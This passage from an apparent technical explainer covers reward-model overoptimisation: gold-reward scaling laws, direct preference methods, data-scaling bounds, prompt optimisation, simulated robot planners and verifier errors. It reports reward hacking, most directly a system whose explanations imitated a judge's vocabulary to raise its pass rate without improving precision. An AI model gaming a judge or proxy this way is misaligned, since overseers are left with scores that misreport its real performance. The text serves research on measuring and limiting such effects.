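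Rare errors affect all of these estimates. If the ratings miss the one flawed output in a million, the χ² bound wrongly puts the gap at zero. A cap on the ratio π/π_ref still limits how often such outputs occur. If people rate 10,000 reference outputs and never see a particular flaw, its probability is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Best-of-16 can multiply that probability by at most 16, so fewer than 0.5% of its outputs have the flaw. To get a lower bound on the true reward, we also need a limit on how much harm one such output can do.

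## How is overoptimisation measured, and what has been found?

To observe overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true reward of optimised outputs at many levels of optimisation pressure. People could rate the outputs, but small changes in quality take many ratings to detect, and every new policy needs new ratings. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead of human raters. This "gold" reward model labels the comparisons used to train the proxy, then scores the optimised outputs without new human ratings. Several of the experiments described earlier use the same design.

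### The gold-reward experiments

Gao and colleagues used the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold reward. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers generated 100,000 pairs of answers, always labelled the answer with the higher gold reward as better, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then used best-of-n or PPO to optimise a GPT-3 model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy, and measured the gold reward in units of its standard deviation.

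With d = √K, two formulas fitted the average gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

They found both formulas by trial and error. They settled on the first using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The second has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be accurate very close to the reference policy, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

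The peak is where the derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, which gives

d = α/(2β), with a peak reward of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning it is α − β log d − β, which gives

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a peak reward of βd.

The table works this out for two made-up sets of coefficients, both with α = 1.

| | Best-of-n, β = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, β = 0.4 |
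|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| K at the peak | 6.25 nats | 20 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| K where the gain is back to zero | 25 nats | 148 nats |

In this example, best-of-n reaches its highest gold reward with about 1,400 samples, but it would need about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. With 60,000 samples, the gold reward is still 1.16. Best-of-n can therefore look fairly safe because it is impractical to draw enough samples to do much damage.

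The peak is harder to predict for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n, because its location depends exponentially on α/β. If the true ratio is 10% higher than the estimate, the reinforcement learning peak moves from 20 nats to 33, while the best-of-n peak moves from 6.25 nats to 7.6. Both formulas must also fail at large enough d, because they fall without limit, whereas the gold reward has a minimum over texts of limited length.

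### What shifts the curve

There was less overoptimisation with larger proxies. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size.

More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't change the gold reward, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. A six-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same K.

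Gao and colleagues trained policies with several KL penalty strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, so it widened the gap between them. Its effect on the gold reward was the same as stopping training earlier.

Part of this fits the theory, because the tilted policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its divergence but is not guaranteed to have the highest true reward. The result is also compatible with experiments in which a KL penalty improved the final policy, since the run without a penalty may have gone on too long. Gao and colleagues tested the penalty with only one policy size and one proxy size, and they warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

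They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh preference data during training. Suppose developers retrain the proxy k times, the policy moves a distance d/k each time, and the coefficients stay the same. Adding up the k gains gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

In the example, with d = 4.5 and k = 4, the extra term raises the gold reward from 1.8 to 4.3. The paper didn't test this prediction. It can't hold for large k, because the formula's infinite slope at zero would make the total gain grow without limit as k increases.

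### Methods without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. If π is the tilted policy for a reward r̂, we can solve its formula for the reward:

r̂(y) = τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inserts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels. Developers can then train the policy directly on the recorded comparisons. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, use the same expression with different loss functions.

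Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether these methods overoptimise too. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths for each method. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to those in the dataset.

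For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as K increased. Runs with a weak penalty often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in K, but a quadratic in d, the form they used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The experiment therefore confirms the general shape of the curve and the choice of √K as the horizontal axis, but it doesn't show which of the two formulas is right.

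Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that nobody compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probabilities, any policy that also does so minimises DPO's loss. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% therefore fits as well as one that gives them 5%, 5% and 90%, because the data contain no information about C. Missing comparisons thus directly leave the DPO policy's probabilities undetermined, whereas in ordinary RLHF they leave an error in the reward model that optimisation may or may not exploit.

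Among models of the same size, how accurately the reward implied by a policy predicted held-out comparisons had no clear relation to the policy's win rate.

### How the best gain grows with preference data

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one that combines the number of comparisons, M, with the divergence, K.

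Their model has a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent and normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, and a policy can choose only among the suitable ones. The designers must choose which pairs to compare before they know the prompt or anything about the rewards. Any policy that uses M comparisons and stays within K nats of a reference policy that ignores rewards then satisfies

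true gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound from K follows from the entropy inequality, as it did for light-tailed errors. The bound from M follows from counting the responses in the comparisons, of which there are at most 2M. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is μ, and a policy can gain only by choosing a response that appears in the data. Let R be a response's true reward, and let Z be the highest value of R − μ among the responses in the data, or 0 if none is positive. The average gain can't exceed the average of Z.

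For any t > 0, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over the suitable responses in the data. On average there are at most 2pM of them, and for a normal reward each term averages exp(t²σ²/2). Therefore

E[exp(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, exp(tE[Z]) is no larger than the left-hand side. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

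The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The argument does not use the labels themselves, so it holds whether or not they are noisy.

With p = 0.01, the bound is 2.3σ for 600 comparisons and 4.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles it. With 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 8.7, so moving more than 8.7 nats can't raise the bound further. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data would justify raising the limit by about 2.3 nats.

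They also show how to get close to the bound. If designers pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, they learn the full ranking of those responses. For large K and M, the best achievable gain is then at least about σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound in the limit. The gap can be larger for realistic numbers. With p = 0.01 and M = 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.7 in the upper bound and 2.0 in the lower, so after taking square roots, the terms that depend on M differ by a factor of about 2.1.

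The model predicts that the true reward levels off under optimisation rather than peaking and then falling. Its proxy is the expected true reward given the data, so the average proxy reward equals the average true reward for every policy that uses only the data. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. The formula therefore limits how much a well-calibrated proxy can achieve, but it doesn't describe how fast a badly calibrated one does harm.

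### Testing the data half of the law

Aouad and colleagues then tested the dependence on M. Their gold reward was a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They labelled 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts and increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts. They sampled 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats. They recorded the highest average gold reward at any n and fitted a + b·f(M) to the results from ten proxies, trying four functions for f.

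The table gives the share of variance that each function explained.

| Proxy, labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, tilted policy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B, noiseless, tilted policy | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it barely separates √(log M) from log M. √(log M) fitted significantly better only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the test of the difference gave a p-value of 1.000. With noisy labels, where about a third of the labels changed, log M fitted slightly better.

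This is because the two functions have almost the same shape over this range. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) departs from a straight line in log M by only about 4% of its total rise. Even a hundredfold increase to 30 million comparisons would not separate them by much, since the gold reward would rise by a further 59% of its earlier increase under √(log M) and 74% under log M.

The experiment's setup also matches the theory only loosely. In the model, a policy gains only from responses that appear in the comparisons, but every test prompt in the experiment was new, so none of the candidate answers had appeared in them. The proxies had to generalise from other answers, and the model represents this generalisation only through the overlap p. The fit drops p and leaves both a and b free, so it doesn't test the constant in the bound. The gold rewards weren't quite normally distributed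 either, and their distribution had a longer lower tail on all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined.

Finally, Aouad and colleagues chose n by looking at the gold reward, which a developer couldn't do, so the measured gain is the best one in hindsight. They did not test the formula with human labels or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Weights, selection and prompts

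Developers can optimise against a proxy by training the model's weights, selecting among its outputs, or rewriting its prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares the three in an exactly solvable example with five outputs. It doesn't run new experiments on language models.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
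| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, while proxy B overrates the most common one. The tilted policy represents training, and best-of-n represents selection. To represent prompts, the paper multiplies each output's probability by exp(tf), where f is a fixed feature that rises from −1 for output a to 2 for output e, and t ranges from −2 to 2.

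The average true reward starts at 0.31. Under proxy A, training raises it to 0.67, but it then falls to 0.40 at τ = 0.05. Selection raises it to a peak of 0.68 with eight samples, but it falls below the starting value at around 90 samples and ends at 0.10. The prompt method ends at 0.60, so it appears to avoid most of the decline.

But the prompt method is safe only because the limit on t happens to lie just beyond the peak. If t could reach 5, this method would also end below the starting value, at 0.29. Under proxy B, all three methods do harm, and the prompt method ends at 0.04. Proxy B is negatively correlated with the true reward from the start, so even weak optimisation makes the policy worse. In this example, where the proxy's errors lie and how strongly the policy is optimised matter more than which method is used.

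Distance from the starting policy doesn't rank the methods by risk either. In another example from the paper, one set of policies moves 0.28 nats from its starting point without widening the gap between proxy and true reward. A second set moves only 0.013 nats but widens the gap, because it shifts probability towards the output that the proxy overrates. This matters particularly for prompts, where a single new instruction can change nearly every answer, so a limit on the number of edited words doesn't limit the KL divergence.

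The paper also cites a production system that improved its prompts automatically, using another language model as the judge. One revision made the system's explanations imitate the judge's vocabulary. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. The revision exploited the judge, but this wasn't overoptimisation in the strict sense because true performance didn't fall.

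### Robot planners

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied simulated robots because the simulator can compute a task's true reward exactly. The planner starts from a cloned policy, a controller that imitates recorded behaviour. At each step it draws 256 noisy versions of that policy's plan and scores the next 20 steps of each with a learned reward. It then averages the plans with weights proportional to exp(score/τ) and carries out the first action. A tilted policy uses the same weights, so a smaller τ means stronger optimisation of the learned reward.

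The planner used the simulator itself to predict the results of its plans, so errors in a model of the environment could not affect the predictions. For comparison, Bakshi and Bose also ran the planner using the true reward to score plans. The table gives the average true reward over an episode, where gentle search means τ = 3 and hard search means τ = 0.01.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | True reward, hard search | Learned reward, gentle search | Learned reward, hard search |
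|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, 2,000 from a crowd | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopping, 2,000 from a crowd | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 |

Hard search against the learned reward did worse than the cloned policy in every row. With the human labels, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the cloned policy always opened it. On the hopping task, hard search did worse than the cloned policy even with the true reward, because it looked only 20 steps ahead and missed later falls. The learned reward therefore explains only part of the loss on that task.

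The problem did not appear on a window-opening task, where harder search helped with every number of labels tested. On the drawer task, harder search started to help at roughly 1,200 synthetic labels, but on the plate task 2,000 labels were not enough.

The change in true reward again followed d(α − βd) within each task, explaining between 79% and 99% of the variance. In the running and hopping tasks, the true reward peaked at a d of about 1. In the drawer and plate tasks, it fell from the start. Bakshi and Bose predicted the initial slope with the linear-Gaussian model's formula, α = ρσ*√2, measuring the correlation ρ and the spread σ* across the planner's proposals. The prediction was within 6% of the measured slope in eleven of thirteen settings.

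This result explains why standard accuracy tests gave no warning. One drawer scorer ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its correlation with the true reward across the planner's proposals was only 0.07. The hopping scorer's correlation with the true reward was only 0.08 on individual steps in its labelled data, but 0.66 across the planner's proposals. A planner has to choose among small variations on one plan, while the labelled pairs may differ much more.

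The scorer trained on human labels had the highest held-out accuracy, at 97%, but was the worst to plan against. The labels agreed with the true ranking in 97.6% of the pairs that the labeller could decide, but the labeller had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose replaced all the labels with the true order, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs. When they used the true order but left out those 55 pairs, it never opened the drawer. Leaving out 55 random pairs instead did not have this effect, so the close pairs seem to have contained information needed for planning.

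Labelling the planner's own episodes helped most. When these made up half of the 500 synthetic labels, the true reward under hard search rose from 504 to 834. A more cautious planner based on the χ² divergence kept 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's reward on the drawer and plate tasks. It estimated the scorer's error from 100 extra comparisons of the planner's own proposals, but most of those comparisons used the true reward, which a deployed robot wouldn't have. When the person who had labelled the training data made the extra comparisons, the drawer opened in only half of the runs, because the comparisons had the same errors as the scorer.

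The study covers only simulated tasks, small networks and two human labellers, and most of its averages come from ten runs.

### What these measures miss

A gold reward is itself a proxy for what people actually want, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any difference between the two. If the gold reward and the proxy reward share an error, such as a preference for confident answers, exploiting that error raises both. Suppose optimisation raises the proxy reward by 3, the gold reward by 2 and the true reward by 0.5. The measured gap between the proxy and gold rewards is then 1, while the real gap between the proxy and true rewards is 2.5.

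One riddle in their data, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows such an error. With n = 10, the selected answer was a sponge, which had a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 30,000, it was a pothole, which is a worse answer but had a higher gold reward of 0.55.

Rewards from automatic checks have a similar problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Suppose the share of answers it accepts rises from 50% to 60% during training, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. The measured reward improves, but the share of all answers that are correct falls from 45% to 42%.

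Nobody can tell from the training record alone whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. Training depends only on which answers the verifier accepts, so the record would have the same distribution if all the accepted answers were correct. Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, in which someone independently checks whether some of the accepted answers are correct. The robot experiments avoid much of this difficulty because the simulator records whether the drawer has opened.

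Averages also hide large differences between questions. On the riddle, the gold reward rose to 0.48 at n = 10, fell to −0.34 at n = 100, and then climbed to 0.55. The curves are smooth only after averaging over many questions, and a stopping point that suits the average can be bad for a particular question.

Rare failures are even easier to miss. If optimisation causes a disaster on one prompt in a thousand, a test with 128 prompts has an 88% chance of including none of them. Bakshi and Bose could look for the worst cases because they had the true reward at each of 2,042 states. In ten of their thirteen settings, hard search gained more true reward on average than the cautious rule did when it knew the true size of the scorer's error. But at its worst state in each setting, hard search lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations, while the cautious rule lost nothing at any state. A robot passes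 through up to 200 states in an episode, so it has many chances to reach a bad one.
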